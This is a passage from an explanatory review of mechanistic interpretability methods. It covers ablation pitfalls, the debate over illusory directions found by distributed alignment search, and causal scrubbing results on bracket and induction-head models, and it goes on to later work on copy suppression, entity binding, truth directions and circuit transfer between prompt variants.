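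When an explanation is tested on new inputs, compensation can hide an omission or make a correct prediction look false. Suppose the circuit omits a head that the model uses on a new prompt format. Scoring the circuit ablates that head, but a backup head inside the circuit takes over, so the score stays high and the omission goes unnoticed. Or suppose a researcher predicts that a head matters on the new prompts, ablates it and sees hardly any drop in performance. The prediction looks false, even though the head may have been doing exactly what the explanation says until it was ablated. Measuring the head's direct contribution in a run with no intervention, as McGrath and colleagues did for layers, helps to catch this second error.

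### Can a successful intervention be an artefact?

Interchange interventions avoid some of these problems because they replace a value with a meaningful one. Researchers often copy only a single direction in a component's activity, meaning one weighted combination of its numbers. Distributed alignment search learns from examples which direction to copy to change the output as intended. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argue that the method can find directions the model does not normally use.

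They illustrate this with a toy network that turns a number *x* into three internal values, (*x*, 0, *x*). Its output is twice the second value plus the third, which equals *x*. The first value has no effect on the output and the second is always 0, so the output normally depends only on the third. Running the network on 1 while copying from its run on 5, but only along the direction that combines the first two values equally, changes the internal values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the input had been 5, although the intervention did not change the third value.

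Makelov and colleagues found what they consider the same effect in GPT-2 small. They trained a direction in the MLP of layer 8 to carry information about which name comes first. Copying the activity along this direction reduced the logit difference by 46.7% on average, but by only 13.5% after they removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output weights map to zero. Copying the MLP's entire activity increased the logit difference by 8%, which is strange if the MLP carries the information. They also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

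A direction in the running total that all layers read and add to did much better. Copying it reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, and the two checks gave similar figures, 127.5% and 123.6%. (Above 100%, the model prefers the other name on average.)

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". Several of them had developed distributed alignment search. They point out that the good direction in the toy network also fails the check. Copying the third value alone gives 5, as it should, but removing the part of that direction that doesn't affect the output reduces the result to 1.8.

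This counterexample works only because Wu and colleagues did not rescale the remaining part to unit length. With rescaling, the output is 5 again, but the supposedly illusory direction also passes the check, so the toy network doesn't show that the check can distinguish good directions from bad ones.

Wu and colleagues also dispute the evidence from real models. The 46.7% reduction changed the model's choice of name in only 4.2% of cases, which they read as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components contribute to this choice, so one that shifts the preference by about half is significant. Wu and colleagues have a better case against a second experiment, on factual recall, which trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. Such a direction may represent only "give the other answer". Makelov and colleagues avoided this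 flaw in the IOI experiment by testing on held-out names, objects and sentence templates.

The deeper disagreement is about what counts as part of the model's mechanism. The MLP might contain two signals about name order that normally cancel out. If so, the intervention revealed something real about the model by separating them. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out, but they think it unlikely because the effect persists with random weights and because their argument predicts such a direction in nearly every MLP between two communicating heads. It would be surprising if all those MLPs took part in the task.

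When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, interchange intervention accuracy was about 4% in the MLP and 70% in the running total. Both groups concluded that the MLP carries hardly any information about name position. The random-weights result is the strongest reason for caution, because a method's success on a component with random weights can't by itself show that training put anything there.

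### Telling the two faults apart

These cases suggest some checks that a researcher can run after a failure, or after a suspicious success.

| Check | Suggests a faulty test | Suggests a faulty explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Compare each head in the ablated run and the undisturbed model | The head departs from its claimed role only in the ablated run | It departs from that role in the undisturbed model too |
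| Repeat the test with another ablation that suits the same claim | The failure disappears | The failure remains |
| Run the test on a compiled network with a known circuit | The correct circuit fails | The correct circuit passes |
| Measure a head's direct contribution before removing it | The contribution is large, but removal changes little | The contribution is small too |
| Copy a whole component as well as one direction | Only the single direction works | Both fail where the explanation predicts success |

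No single check can establish whether the explanation or the test is at fault. On DoubleIO, for example, head 8.6 behaves differently in the circuit and in the model, which suggests that the test is at fault. But in the undisturbed model, the head divides its attention between the two names, which the original explanation didn't predict.

Researchers can also abuse this kind of checking. If any failure might be due to the test, someone who likes an explanation can keep changing the test until the explanation passes. Miller and colleagues list six choices that go into an ablation test, with options that give 384 combinations, though some make little sense. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same combination. Philosophers of science recognise this as a general difficulty, because a prediction always tests a theory together with assumptions about the experiment.

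Blaming the test is more credible when the diagnosis makes a prediction that could have failed. The S2 Hacking account implied that restoring paths from the second "Mary" would lower the circuit's score, and it did. Researchers also have to apply the same complaint to results they like. Anyone who dismisses the 2.586 on TripleIO as a product of mean ablation needs a reason to keep the 0.895 on the original prompts, which came from the same procedure. Nainani and colleagues' reason is that the original prompts repeat only John's name, so the ablation has no second repetition to remove.

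## What does it look like when researchers rewrite the explanation?

If researchers check the test and the failure remains, they have to change the explanation. Nainani and colleagues changed the IOI circuit only slightly, adding connections between heads it already contained. In other cases, researchers have had to change their account of what the components do.

### Causal scrubbing

*Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes a method that lets researchers revise an explanation step by step and score it after each change. An explanation implies that some of the network's internal values are interchangeable. If a component represents only whether a number is greater than 3, its value on an input containing 9 should work just as well on an input containing 6. Causal scrubbing makes such swaps throughout the network at the same time and measures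 how much worse the network performs.

Suppose a network takes three numbers and has to say whether either of the first two is greater than 3. A researcher claims that component A checks the first number, component B checks the second, and component C doesn't matter. One run of the test works like this:

1. Pick a random input, such as (6, 1, 2). The right answer is yes.
2. Replace A's value with its value on a random input whose first number is also greater than 3, such as (9, 5, 0).
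3. Replace B's value with its value on a random input whose second number is also 3 or less, such as (2, 3, 8).
4. Replace C's value with its value on any random input.
5. Let the network finish, and compare its answer with the right answer for (6, 1, 2).

If the claims are right, the network should still output "yes". Each exchange is a kind of interchange intervention, and Geiger (2025) includes causal scrubbing among the methods that causal abstraction unifies.

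The score depends on the network's loss, which is a penalty for bad predictions. In Redwood Research's two case studies, the loss is the average of −ln(p) over many runs, where p is the probability the network assigns to the right answer.

loss recovered = (baseline loss − scrubbed loss) ÷ (baseline loss − original loss)

The original loss is the undisturbed network's loss, and the scrubbed loss is the loss after the exchanges. The baseline is the loss when the relevant part of the network has no information about the input. A score of 100% means that the exchanges did not increase the loss on average, and 0% means that the scrubbed loss was no better than the baseline. All the inputs come from the original dataset, but the test combines their internal values in new ways, which can expose errors that don't show up when the network runs normally on that dataset.

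### A network that checks brackets

Redwood Research first applied the method to a three-layer transformer that classifies sequences of up to 40 round brackets as balanced or unbalanced. The researchers had already studied this network with other methods and believed that its answer is based on information from three attention heads. In their hypothesis, heads 1.0 and 2.0 check whether there are as many opening brackets as closing ones (the count test), and head 2.1 checks whether every opening bracket is closed later (the nesting test). This hypothesis recovered 88% of the loss.

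A plot of head 2.0's output showed one error in the explanation. The sequence ")(()" passes the count test, but head 2.0 treated sequences like it as unbalanced because they start with a closing bracket. The researchers revised the explanation to say that heads 1.0 and 2.0 also check for an opening bracket at the start. The score rose to 93%, and the loss on balanced sequences fell from 1.31 to 0.65.

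They then specified where the three heads get their information. In their account, head 0.0 attends evenly from each bracket to that bracket and all later ones, so it can compute the share of opening brackets from that point to the end. The count test needs only the share at the first bracket, while the nesting test needs the shares at every position.

| What the hypothesis claims | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
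|---|---|---|---|
| Count test and nesting test | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| Count test also checks the first bracket | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| As above, specifying the source of the count test | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| Revised count test, specifying the source of the nesting test | 0.97 | 77% | 85% |
| As above, with a correction for head 0.0's attention | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| Both sources specified, with the correction | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |

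Head 0.0 also attends a little to earlier brackets, so the researchers replaced the simple share with a weighted one that accounts for this. The score rose from 77% to 84%, and the revised algorithm still classifies every sequence correctly.

Adding detail usually lowered the score, because a more specific hypothesis allows more exchanges. The final hypothesis combines values from up to 51 inputs in a single run, so there are many places where a small error can lower the score.

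The final hypothesis scores 72%, which is worse than a guess that ignores the brackets would score. Balanced sequences make up 26% of the data, so always giving a 26% probability of "balanced" would produce a loss of 0.57. The baseline loss was 4.30, which the researchers got by shuffling the network's very confident answers among the sequences. On the same scale, the constant guess would score 87%, which the first hypothesis barely beats.

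Still, this comparison is harsh on the explanation, because the original network is so confident that an exchange leading to a wrong answer incurs a very large penalty. Measured by accuracy, the final hypothesis scores 82%, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced". It captures part of how the network works but leaves something out. The researchers found some evidence that head 1.1 detects nesting errors and passes this information to head 2.0 along a path that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant.

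### Revising the account of induction heads

The standard explanation of induction heads did much worse. In *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, the same group tested it on a two-layer model with eight attention heads per layer and no MLPs. Suppose a text mentions "Dursley", which the model splits into "D", "urs" and "ley". When "urs" appears again, an induction head should attend to the earlier "ley" and raise the probability that "ley" comes next.

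An attention head gives the most weight to positions whose keys match the query it computes at the current position, and it copies information, called the value, from them. In the standard explanation, the query comes only from the current token ("urs"). The key comes only from a previous token head, which has recorded at "ley" that the token before it was "urs". The value comes only from the token "ley".

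The researchers tested the model's predictions on web text after tokens for which induction tends to help. When they ran the induction heads on an unrelated text, the model's loss rose from 0.160 to 0.213. The scores below are the share of this 0.053 difference that each version of the explanation recovered, first for each claim separately and then for all three together.

| Version | Query | Key | Value | All |
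|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard explanation | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Other first-layer heads contribute too | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Four first-layer heads run undisturbed | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Three of those heads act as if they attend only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| The previous token head makes exceptions for certain tokens | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

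The standard explanation was wrong mainly because it was too restrictive. First-layer heads often attend to the current token, and the induction heads use their output. The induction heads may also respond more strongly when several tokens match, such as "D" and "urs" rather than just "urs".

The 91% version did best, but it left four first-layer heads undisturbed without explaining what they do. The researchers examined three of these heads and found that they mostly attend to copies of the current token. In the first layer, every copy of a token supplies the same information, so attending to an earlier copy has the same effect as attending to the current token. The researchers added this claim to the hypothesis and averaged out the previous token head's attention again. They accepted a drop of five percentage points to get a more specific explanation.

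In the last revision, the researchers wrote a short list of exceptions, cases in which the previous token head behaves unusually, including after quotation marks and after "a" or "an". In "I've", for example, the head skips the apostrophe and attends from "ve" to "I". This revision recovered another three points, but the researchers acknowledged that the rule was partly wrong and omitted many cases. A list of exceptions like this is hard to distinguish from an ad hoc repair. The scores also apply only to the selected tokens, and they were lower when the researchers included all tokens.

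### How false hypotheses can pass

A hypothesis can score well and still be wrong. The first version of the bracket hypothesis scored 88% despite a wrong claim about two heads, because few sequences have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but start with a closing one. Redwood Research warn that causal scrubbing tends to miss this kind of mistake when two features are highly correlated in the data. If the features are perfectly correlated, the method cannot distinguish them.

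Errors can also cancel out. Suppose a network should add up several numbers, the last of which is always 1 or −1, but its answer is always 2 too high. A researcher wrongly claims that it ignores the last number. Causal scrubbing then replaces that number at random:

- In half of the runs the number stays the same, and the error is still 2.
- In a quarter, 1 becomes −1, and the error falls to 0.
- In a quarter, −1 becomes 1, and the error rises to 4.

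The average error is still 2, so the false hypothesis gets a perfect score if the loss is the size of the error. Researchers could detect the problem by checking each run separately, since the undisturbed network never has an error of 0 or 4.

In the bracket study, a hypothesis's score rose from 77% to 84% when the researchers split the input to head 2.1 into several parts and sampled each part from a different sequence. They didn't think the explanation had improved, because sampling the parts separately had diluted misleading signals that the original hypothesis would have let through.

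Redwood Research proposes adding an adversary to the test, who can make a hypothesis more specific in whatever way changes the result most. In the bracket study, the adversary could require the parts to come from the same sequence, which would bring the score back down to 77%. If an explanation omits something important, the adversary can point it out. But the researchers had not worked out what to do if the adversary divides up the network's computation in a way that is incompatible with the original hypothesis.

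One of the method's developers later commented that they had been wrong to think they knew what the scores meant. They suggested judging explanations by whether they help with another task, such as finding inputs that fool the model. In another comment, a developer said that the poor scores had helped persuade the group to stop working on interpretability. Other commenters were more positive about explanations in general. One worried that causal scrubbing sets too high a standard, and another reported that an explanation of how a small network does modular arithmetic had held up quite well.

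### From negative name movers to copy suppression

Causal scrubbing can give an explanation a higher score for leaving out components that suppress a behaviour, such as the negative name mover heads in the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues could only guess why a model would have these heads.

In *Copy Suppression*, researchers studied one of these heads, 10.7, on ordinary web text and found that it has a more general role:

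1. Earlier components predict a token that has already appeared in the text. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they predict "love".
2. Head 10.7 attends to the earlier "love".
3. It lowers the logit of "love", which makes the correct word, "war", more likely.

The same thing happens on IOI prompts. The name mover heads predict "Mary", which has already appeared, so head 10.7 attends to that name and makes the model less likely to predict it. Copying is correct here, so the head seemed to do nothing useful. On ordinary text, copying is often a mistake, and the head improves the model's predictions overall.

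The researchers sampled from the 5% of predictions that the head affected most, which accounted for half of its total benefit, and found that 80% of the sample met their criteria for copy suppression. They also examined the head's weights. For 84.7% of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to a token put it among the ten whose logits the head lowered most. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, when the model was about to predict a token, the head attended most to that same token. These weight checks cover far more tokens than a set of prompts could, although they test the head in a simplified setting.

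To find out how much of the head's behaviour this explains, the researchers removed everything it does except copy suppression. They compared the result with replacing its whole direct contribution to the output with an average:

effect explained = 1 − (divergence with only copy suppression left ÷ divergence with the whole contribution averaged)

The divergence is the KL divergence from the full model's predictions, averaged over web text. Copy suppression explained 76.9% of the head's effect, and 88.1% in the 1% of cases where replacing the head's output with its average did the most damage. The original description has no comparable score, because Wang and colleagues made no claims about ordinary text.

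The new account also connects two earlier observations. Other researchers had found heads that do the opposite of induction, lowering the probability of a token that followed an earlier match. In GPT-2 small, head 10.7 does this more strongly than any other head, even on random tokens that contain no names, so the role that had seemed specific to one task was part of a broader pattern.

About 23% of the head's effect remains unexplained. The researchers didn't establish exactly when copy suppression occurs or how strong it will be in a given context. They found that the heads also respond to information other than the predicted token, and the three steps don't account for this. They saw signs of the same behaviour in other models but hadn't worked out its mechanism there.

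### Three ways to find a bound entity

The original explanation of entity binding worked on short inputs but became less accurate as inputs got longer. Binding means connecting things that belong together. A model that reads "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" has to connect Ann with pie to answer "What does Ann love?" Earlier research suggested that models do this by position, working out that Ann is in the second group and retrieving the food from that group.

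*Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested this explanation on lists of up to 20 groups and compared the positional mechanism with two others. A lexical mechanism looks for the group that contains the word in the question, wherever that group is in the list. A reflexive mechanism uses a pointer directly to the answer's token.

The three mechanisms normally give the same answer, so the researchers had to create a case where the mechanisms give different answers. They used an interchange intervention, copying the model's internal state at the last token of the second prompt into its run on the first prompt.

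| Group | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann, ale | Joe, ale |
| 2 | Joe, jam | Ann, pie |
| 3 | Pete, pie | Pete, jam |
| 4 | Tim, tea | Tim, tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |

If the copied state contains a position, the model should answer "jam", from the second group of the first prompt. If it contains the word "Ann", the answer should be "ale", and if it contains a pointer to "pie", the answer should be "pie". An answer of "tea" would mean that the intervention had no effect.

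In a 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2, position determined the answer almost completely when it pointed to the first or last of 20 groups, but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle of the list. Many answers that fit none of the three mechanisms came from groups near the one position pointed to, which suggests that the positional signal is still there but imprecise. The other two mechanisms, lexical and reflexive, each point to one exact group.

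Word order explains why the model may need the reflexive mechanism. Information in these models only moves forward through the text, so in "Tim loves tea", information about "tea" can't reach the token "Tim", which comes first. To answer "Who loves tea?", the model therefore can't look for a name that has been marked with "tea". Gur-Arieh and colleagues propose that it first retrieves a pointer to "Tim" and then follows it.

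Their main experiment couldn't distinguish this pointer from the answer itself, so they ran another. They changed the second prompt so that its answer was "cod", which didn't appear in the first prompt. If the state copied into the first prompt already contained the answer, the model should say "cod", but a pointer to "cod" would have nothing to point to. The model did not say "cod", though it did when they copied the state one layer later, after retrieval. A general tendency to avoid words missing from the prompt therefore can't explain why it didn't say "cod" the first time.

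### How well the joint model predicts

Gur-Arieh and colleagues then combined the three mechanisms in a formula that gives each group *i* a logit:

logit(i) = positional weight × bell curve at i + lexical weight (if i = L) + reflexive weight (if i = R)

The bell curve is centred on the group that the positional mechanism points to, and its width depends on that group's place in the list. L and R are the groups that the lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to, and their weights also depend on their places in the list. The researchers ran 150 interventions for each of the 8,000 combinations of three groups and averaged the model's probabilities for each combination. They fitted the formula to 70% of these averages and used 15% for validation and 15% for testing.

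They measured the match by Jensen-Shannon similarity, which is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions that don't overlap. Each group contained three items, and the scores vary with which item the question asked for.

| Version of the formula | First item | Second item | Third item |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without the lexical mechanism | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
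| Without the reflexive mechanism | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Without the positional mechanism | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Position only, as a bell curve | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Position only, as one exact group | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The researchers emphasise that the average rises from 0.44 for the original explanation to 0.95 for the joint model. But the original explanation does worse than giving every group the same probability, because it puts all the probability on one group and is often wrong. Letting the position be imprecise alone raises the average to about 0.76, so more than half of the improvement comes from correcting the old mechanism, and the rest comes from adding the two new ones.

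The score of 0.95 measures how well the formula predicts average probabilities over many interventions, not the percentage of individual answers it predicts correctly. It covers only how the model chooses among the groups. The formula adds the three contributions together, although Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that they affect each other. For example, when the lexical and positional mechanisms point to nearby groups, the lexical contribution gets stronger and the positional one gets weaker.

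They found the same broad pattern in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, but fitted the formula to only two of the smaller ones. When they inserted filler sentences between the groups, the mix of mechanisms changed little, even when the text was ten times as long. But with 10,000 tokens of filler, the lexical mechanism had weakened, and the model had almost no positional information about the first half of the list, apart from the first group. Weights fitted to short lists would therefore be wrong for very long texts.

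### A second dimension for truth

Researchers have also had to revise their account of how models represent whether a statement is true. They record a model's internal activity on true and false statements and look for a direction that separates the two. But Levinstein and Herrmann found that such classifiers failed to generalise. A direction found on statements like "Paris is in France" might not work on negated ones like "Paris is not in France".

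*Truth is Universal* (2024) explains this failure by proposing that models represent truth along at least two dimensions. Along one, which the researchers call the general truth direction, true statements are on one side and false ones on the other, whether or not they contain a negation. Along the second, the sides are reversed for negated statements. An example with invented numbers shows how this could mislead a classifier.

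| Statement | General direction | Second direction | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative and true | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Affirmative and false | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Negated and true | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Negated and false | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The two directions always agree on affirmative statements, so training a classifier only on these doesn't favor either one. A classifier that uses their sum separates true from false affirmative statements perfectly. On negated statements, the sum is always 0, so the classifier does no better than chance. If the second direction were twice as strong, the classifier would get every negated statement wrong.

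*Truth is Universal* reports that the general direction also works on realistic lies, and on topics and types of statement that the researchers hadn't used to find it. However, they tested only a limited number of these, and their lie detector uses only one of the two dimensions. They also didn't test how changing a model's activity along these directions affects its output, so the evidence shows that a classifier can read truth from the activity, but not that the model uses either direction to produce its answers.

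### Do extra parts always improve the fit?

These revisions kept different amounts of the original explanation. In the bracket study, the researchers replaced a claim about two heads that was wrong even on the original data. In the copy suppression study, the original description of head 10.7 was accurate for IOI prompts but was a special case of something more general. The account of entity binding still includes the positional mechanism, but that mechanism now explains less of the model's behaviour.

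One objection to revisions that add adjustable parts is that they can always fit the data they were built on at least as well as the original explanation, because the researcher can set the new parts to zero. With 20 groups, the joint formula for entity binding has 44 adjustable numbers and the original positional explanation has none, so some improvement in fit was guaranteed.

Testing on held-out data helps only to a limited extent here, because the held-out combinations come from the same grid as the ones used for fitting, and most differ only slightly from a combination the researchers had already used. The results for different questions are better evidence. Removing the lexical mechanism hardly affects the score when the question asks for the first item in a group, but lowers it from 0.94 to 0.75 when the question asks for the third. The reflexive mechanism shows the reverse pattern.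 We would expect this if information can only move forward through the text, but would have no reason to expect it if the new parts merely made the formula more flexible. The "cod" result is also hard to explain as better fitting, because the experiment tested a prediction that didn't depend on the fitted weights.

Causal scrubbing faces a different version of the objection, because a researcher can always score 100% by claiming that everything in the network matters, since the test then permits no exchanges. A higher score is therefore only impressive if the explanation hasn't become vaguer. The 86% version of the induction explanation may well be better than the 91% version by that standard, but researchers have no agreed way to weigh a five-point drop in score against a more specific claim.

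The objection doesn't apply to copy suppression in the same way. The explanation is scored by removing everything the head does except what the three steps describe, so adding more of the head's behaviour to the explanation would raise the score but make the description more complicated. The researchers kept the simpler description and left 23% unexplained.

The truth directions are the most vulnerable to the objection. If the truth subspace has "at least" two dimensions, researchers could add another dimension each time the explanation fails on a new kind of statement. The second dimension is more than a patch if the general direction still works on kinds of statement that researchers didn't use to find it.

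## When should one explanation be narrowed or divided by type of input?

The revisions described so far kept a single explanation for all inputs. Researchers can also leave an explanation unchanged but claim that it holds for fewer inputs, or use a separate explanation for each type of input.

### Narrowing the account of Chinchilla's multiple-choice heads

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, studied how the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model answers multiple-choice questions. Each prompt had an exam-style question and four answers labelled A to D, and the model had to output the letter of the correct answer. They focused on how the model gets from the correct answer to its letter, rather than how it determines which answer is correct.

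Attention heads called "correct letter heads" do much of this work. From the end of the prompt, they attend to the label of the right answer and copy that letter into the output. A head's queries and keys determine where it attends. The researchers guessed that these heads' queries represent something like "third item in the list" and that each label's key represents its place in the list. If so, the choice of labels shouldn't matter.

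To test this, they used ordinary prompts to reduce each head's queries and keys to three dimensions. They copied the heads' attention from a run on one question into a run on another and measured how far the model moved towards the first question's letter. On ordinary prompts, the reduced version worked as well as the full one. They then repeated the test on altered prompts.

| Change to the prompt | Result |
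|---|---|
| Full stops or semicolons between the answers instead of line breaks | No significant difference |
| No introductory sentence | No significant difference |
| Random capitals such as O, E, B, P as labels | Only a third to a half of the loss recovered |
| The numbers 1 to 4 as labels | The model does badly even when undisturbed, and the heads seem not to contribute |

The result for numbers is weak evidence about the explanation, because the model can't do the task well in that format. Random letters are a fairer test, and the explanation held only partly for them. The queries and keys pointed in roughly the same directions as before, but they were smaller. Lieberum and colleagues concluded that the heads use both a general feature, the place in the list, and something specific to the labels A to D. They also suggested that the model may have seen few lists with random letters in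 training, so the general feature works less well on them.

Afterwards they claimed less. They still wrote the heads' algorithm as a short program, but said its variable names were correct only "to a first approximation". They also limited their conclusions about what the heads represent to the exact distribution they had tested. But they found largely the same components on artificial questions that asked which option matched a given word, which suggests that the account applies a little beyond that distribution.

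Limiting an explanation to the inputs already tested is honest, but the explanation then predicts nothing about new ones. For example, it doesn't predict how the model would handle a list labelled 1, 2, C, D, which Lieberum and colleagues mention as a case where the details would matter. Their results support the more useful claim that the account holds for the labels A to D with various separators, and holds less well for unfamiliar labels. Other researchers could test that claim on new prompts and find it wrong.

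The study also found that most MLPs that contributed directly to the answer helped strongly with only one or two of the four letters, and that some heads attended mostly to one fixed letter. A skill that looks general may therefore depend partly on components that each handle only some inputs, which is a reason to consider dividing the explanation.

### One circuit can contain two mechanisms

A high faithfulness score on a set of prompts doesn't show that the model processes them all in the same way. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, demonstrated this by mixing two tasks. Half of their 600 prompts were additions such as "10 + 50 =", and the other half were entity-binding prompts, which give the locations of two objects in boxes and then request the contents of one box.

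Their method estimates how much each connection in the model matters on each prompt, averages these estimates over all the prompts, and keeps the top 5% of connections. The averaging treats every prompt as an example of the same computation. They scored the circuits by logit difference, using the faithfulness formula that subtracts the baseline. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model from Meta with 8 billion parameters:

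| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuits for the separate tasks are nearly useless on each other's prompts, but the mixed circuit does at least as well on each task as that task's own circuit. This is because the mixed circuit is mostly the other two merged. Of its connections, 28% are in both the addition and entity-binding circuits, 15% are only in the addition circuit, 55% are only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% are in neither. The merging can't be seen from the mixed circuit's faithfulness scores.

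Merging doesn't always happen. With a cruder method of estimating which connections matter, the mixed circuit scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding. Rai and colleagues therefore say that merging can happen without showing up in the score.

### Testing circuits on each other's prompts

A model may use different mechanisms for prompts that researchers treat as one task. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 prompt variants for four tasks: IOI, entity binding, addition and completing a repeated sequence. Some IOI variants added a third person or replaced the names with "Person X" and "Person Y". Some entity-binding variants had longer lists or asked about a different place in the list.

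They found a separate circuit for each variant and ran transfer tests between variants that differed in one respect. For each test, they calculated how far the transferred circuit fell short of the circuit found on the target variant:

shortfall = score of the target's own circuit − score of the transferred circuit

Both scores come from the same 200 held-out prompts. Some shortfall could arise by chance, so the researchers estimated a noise floor for each variant:

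1. Draw 200 prompts at random from the variant's 200 test prompts, allowing repeats, and calculate the faithfulness of the variant's own circuit on them.
2. Do this again with a fresh draw, and record the difference between the two scores.
3. Repeat 2,000 times, and take the difference that 95% of the repetitions stay below.

A transfer failed if the shortfall was larger than the floors of both variants. The median floor was 0.056. One pair was left out because one variant's floor was about 1.22. On that variant, the fully ablated model scored almost the same as the full model, so the faithfulness formula divided by a number close to zero.

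Of the remaining 136 pairs, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in one direction and 7 in neither. The failures could be large. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model from Alibaba, the circuit for questions about the first of eight items scored 0.27 on questions about the last item, where that variant's own circuit scored 0.93. (The main text of the paper gives 0.93 as the first-item circuit's score on its own questions, but the full results put that at 0.80.)

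The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the strongest evidence for separate mechanisms. In the table below, the number in brackets is the score of the target variant's own circuit.

| Model | Variants A and B | A's circuit on B | B's circuit on A |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | IOI with names; IOI with letters | 0.56 (0.83) | 0.60 (0.73) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | IOI with names; IOI with letters | 0.76 (0.84) | 0.66 (0.93) |
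| Llama-3.1-8B | IOI with names; IOI with letters | 0.78 (0.92) | 0.79 (0.90) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | IOI with three people; IOI with a filler clause | 0.91 (0.98) | 0.73 (0.98) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Binding, third item; binding, last item | 0.39 (0.93) | 0.96 (1.08) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Binding, fourth item; binding, last item | 0.63 (0.93) | 0.92 (0.98) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Binding, first item; binding, last item | 0.52 (0.91) | 0.79 (0.97) |

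Only the change from names to letters failed both ways in all three models. It's also a bigger change than it seems, because the prompt now ends with "Person" and the model has to supply the letter that follows.

The counts depend on a rule under which a transferred circuit fails only if it scores too low. A circuit that scores far above 1 still passes, although a score of 2 is as far from the model's behaviour as a score of 0. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, the circuit found on lists of eight items scored 1.98 on lists of two and passed. A circuit can also fail despite being closer to the model's behaviour than the variant's own circuit. Qwen's last-item circuit scored 0.96 on questions about the third item, which counted as a failure because that variant's own circuit scored 1.08, even though 0.96 is closer to 1. If researchers measured distance from 1 instead, that pair would no longer fail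 in both directions, and some pairs that now fail in only one direction would fail in both.

A failure can also be real but too small to justify two explanations. For example, two of the five addition pairs count as one-way, although no addition circuit fell short by more than 0.03. The test detects such small differences because addition has very low noise floors.

The noise floor also measures only variation between samples of test prompts. It doesn't include variation in the circuit search, which might return a different circuit on another set of prompts. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit found on three-item lists scored 0.41 on those lists, while the circuits found on every other length scored at least 0.82 on the same lists. The search evidently did badly on three-item lists, so matching the score of the circuit it found there was a very easy test.

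### Grouping prompts without labels

Rai and colleagues knew which variant each prompt came from. Often researchers won't know in advance which differences matter to the model, so the paper also proposes a way to let the model's own activity suggest the groups:

1. For each prompt, estimate how much every connection matters.
2. Keep the smallest set of connections that together account for 99% of the total, which turns the prompt into a long list of yes-or-no entries.
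3. Compress each list to 20 numbers.
4. Put prompts with similar numbers into the same group.
5. Find a circuit for each group in the usual way.

On mixtures of different tasks, this worked very well. In all three models, every group contained prompts from only one task.

Within a single task, the results were more mixed. For the seven pairs of variants that failed in both directions, the method mostly put the two variants in different groups. All of the IOI prompts and 87% to 99% of the entity-binding prompts were in groups dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random groups. The circuits separated the variants less than the groups did. Different circuits clearly covered different variants in four of the seven pairs, and less clearly in a fifth. Random groups produced this separation in two of the seven. For all the other pairs, the method was not consistently better than random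 grouping.

The entity-binding groups have some independent support. In both larger models, the method separated questions about the first and last of eight items but mixed up most of the positions in between. This fits the results of Gur-Arieh and colleagues, who used interchange interventions and found that position was a precise signal at the ends of a list but an imprecise one in the middle.

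But the method also separates prompts that don't need separate explanations. In Llama, it separated two-number additions from three-number additions without error, although the other type's circuit worked as well on each type as its own. So prompts can look different at the level of connections even when one circuit handles both. Rai and colleagues therefore treat the groups as hypotheses.

An automatic rule chose the number of groups for the mixtures of tasks. Within a single task, the same rule divided the prompts too finely, typically into ten groups when there were only two or three variants. The researchers therefore set the number of groups to the number of variants, which someone investigating an unfamiliar task could not do.

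### Different circuits that do the same job

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) compared how circuits look with what they do. They used a copying task made of unrelated words. The model reads five words and a target word, then ten other words, then the first five again, and should predict the target.

Some words are much rarer than others in the models' training text, so the researchers divided the vocabulary into four frequency bands, using lower-case words of matching lengths. A fifth set, the control, contained words sampled from all four bands according to their frequency. The researchers searched for circuits on three fresh samples of prompts for each of the five conditions in each of five Pythia models, which had 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and obtained 75 circuits.

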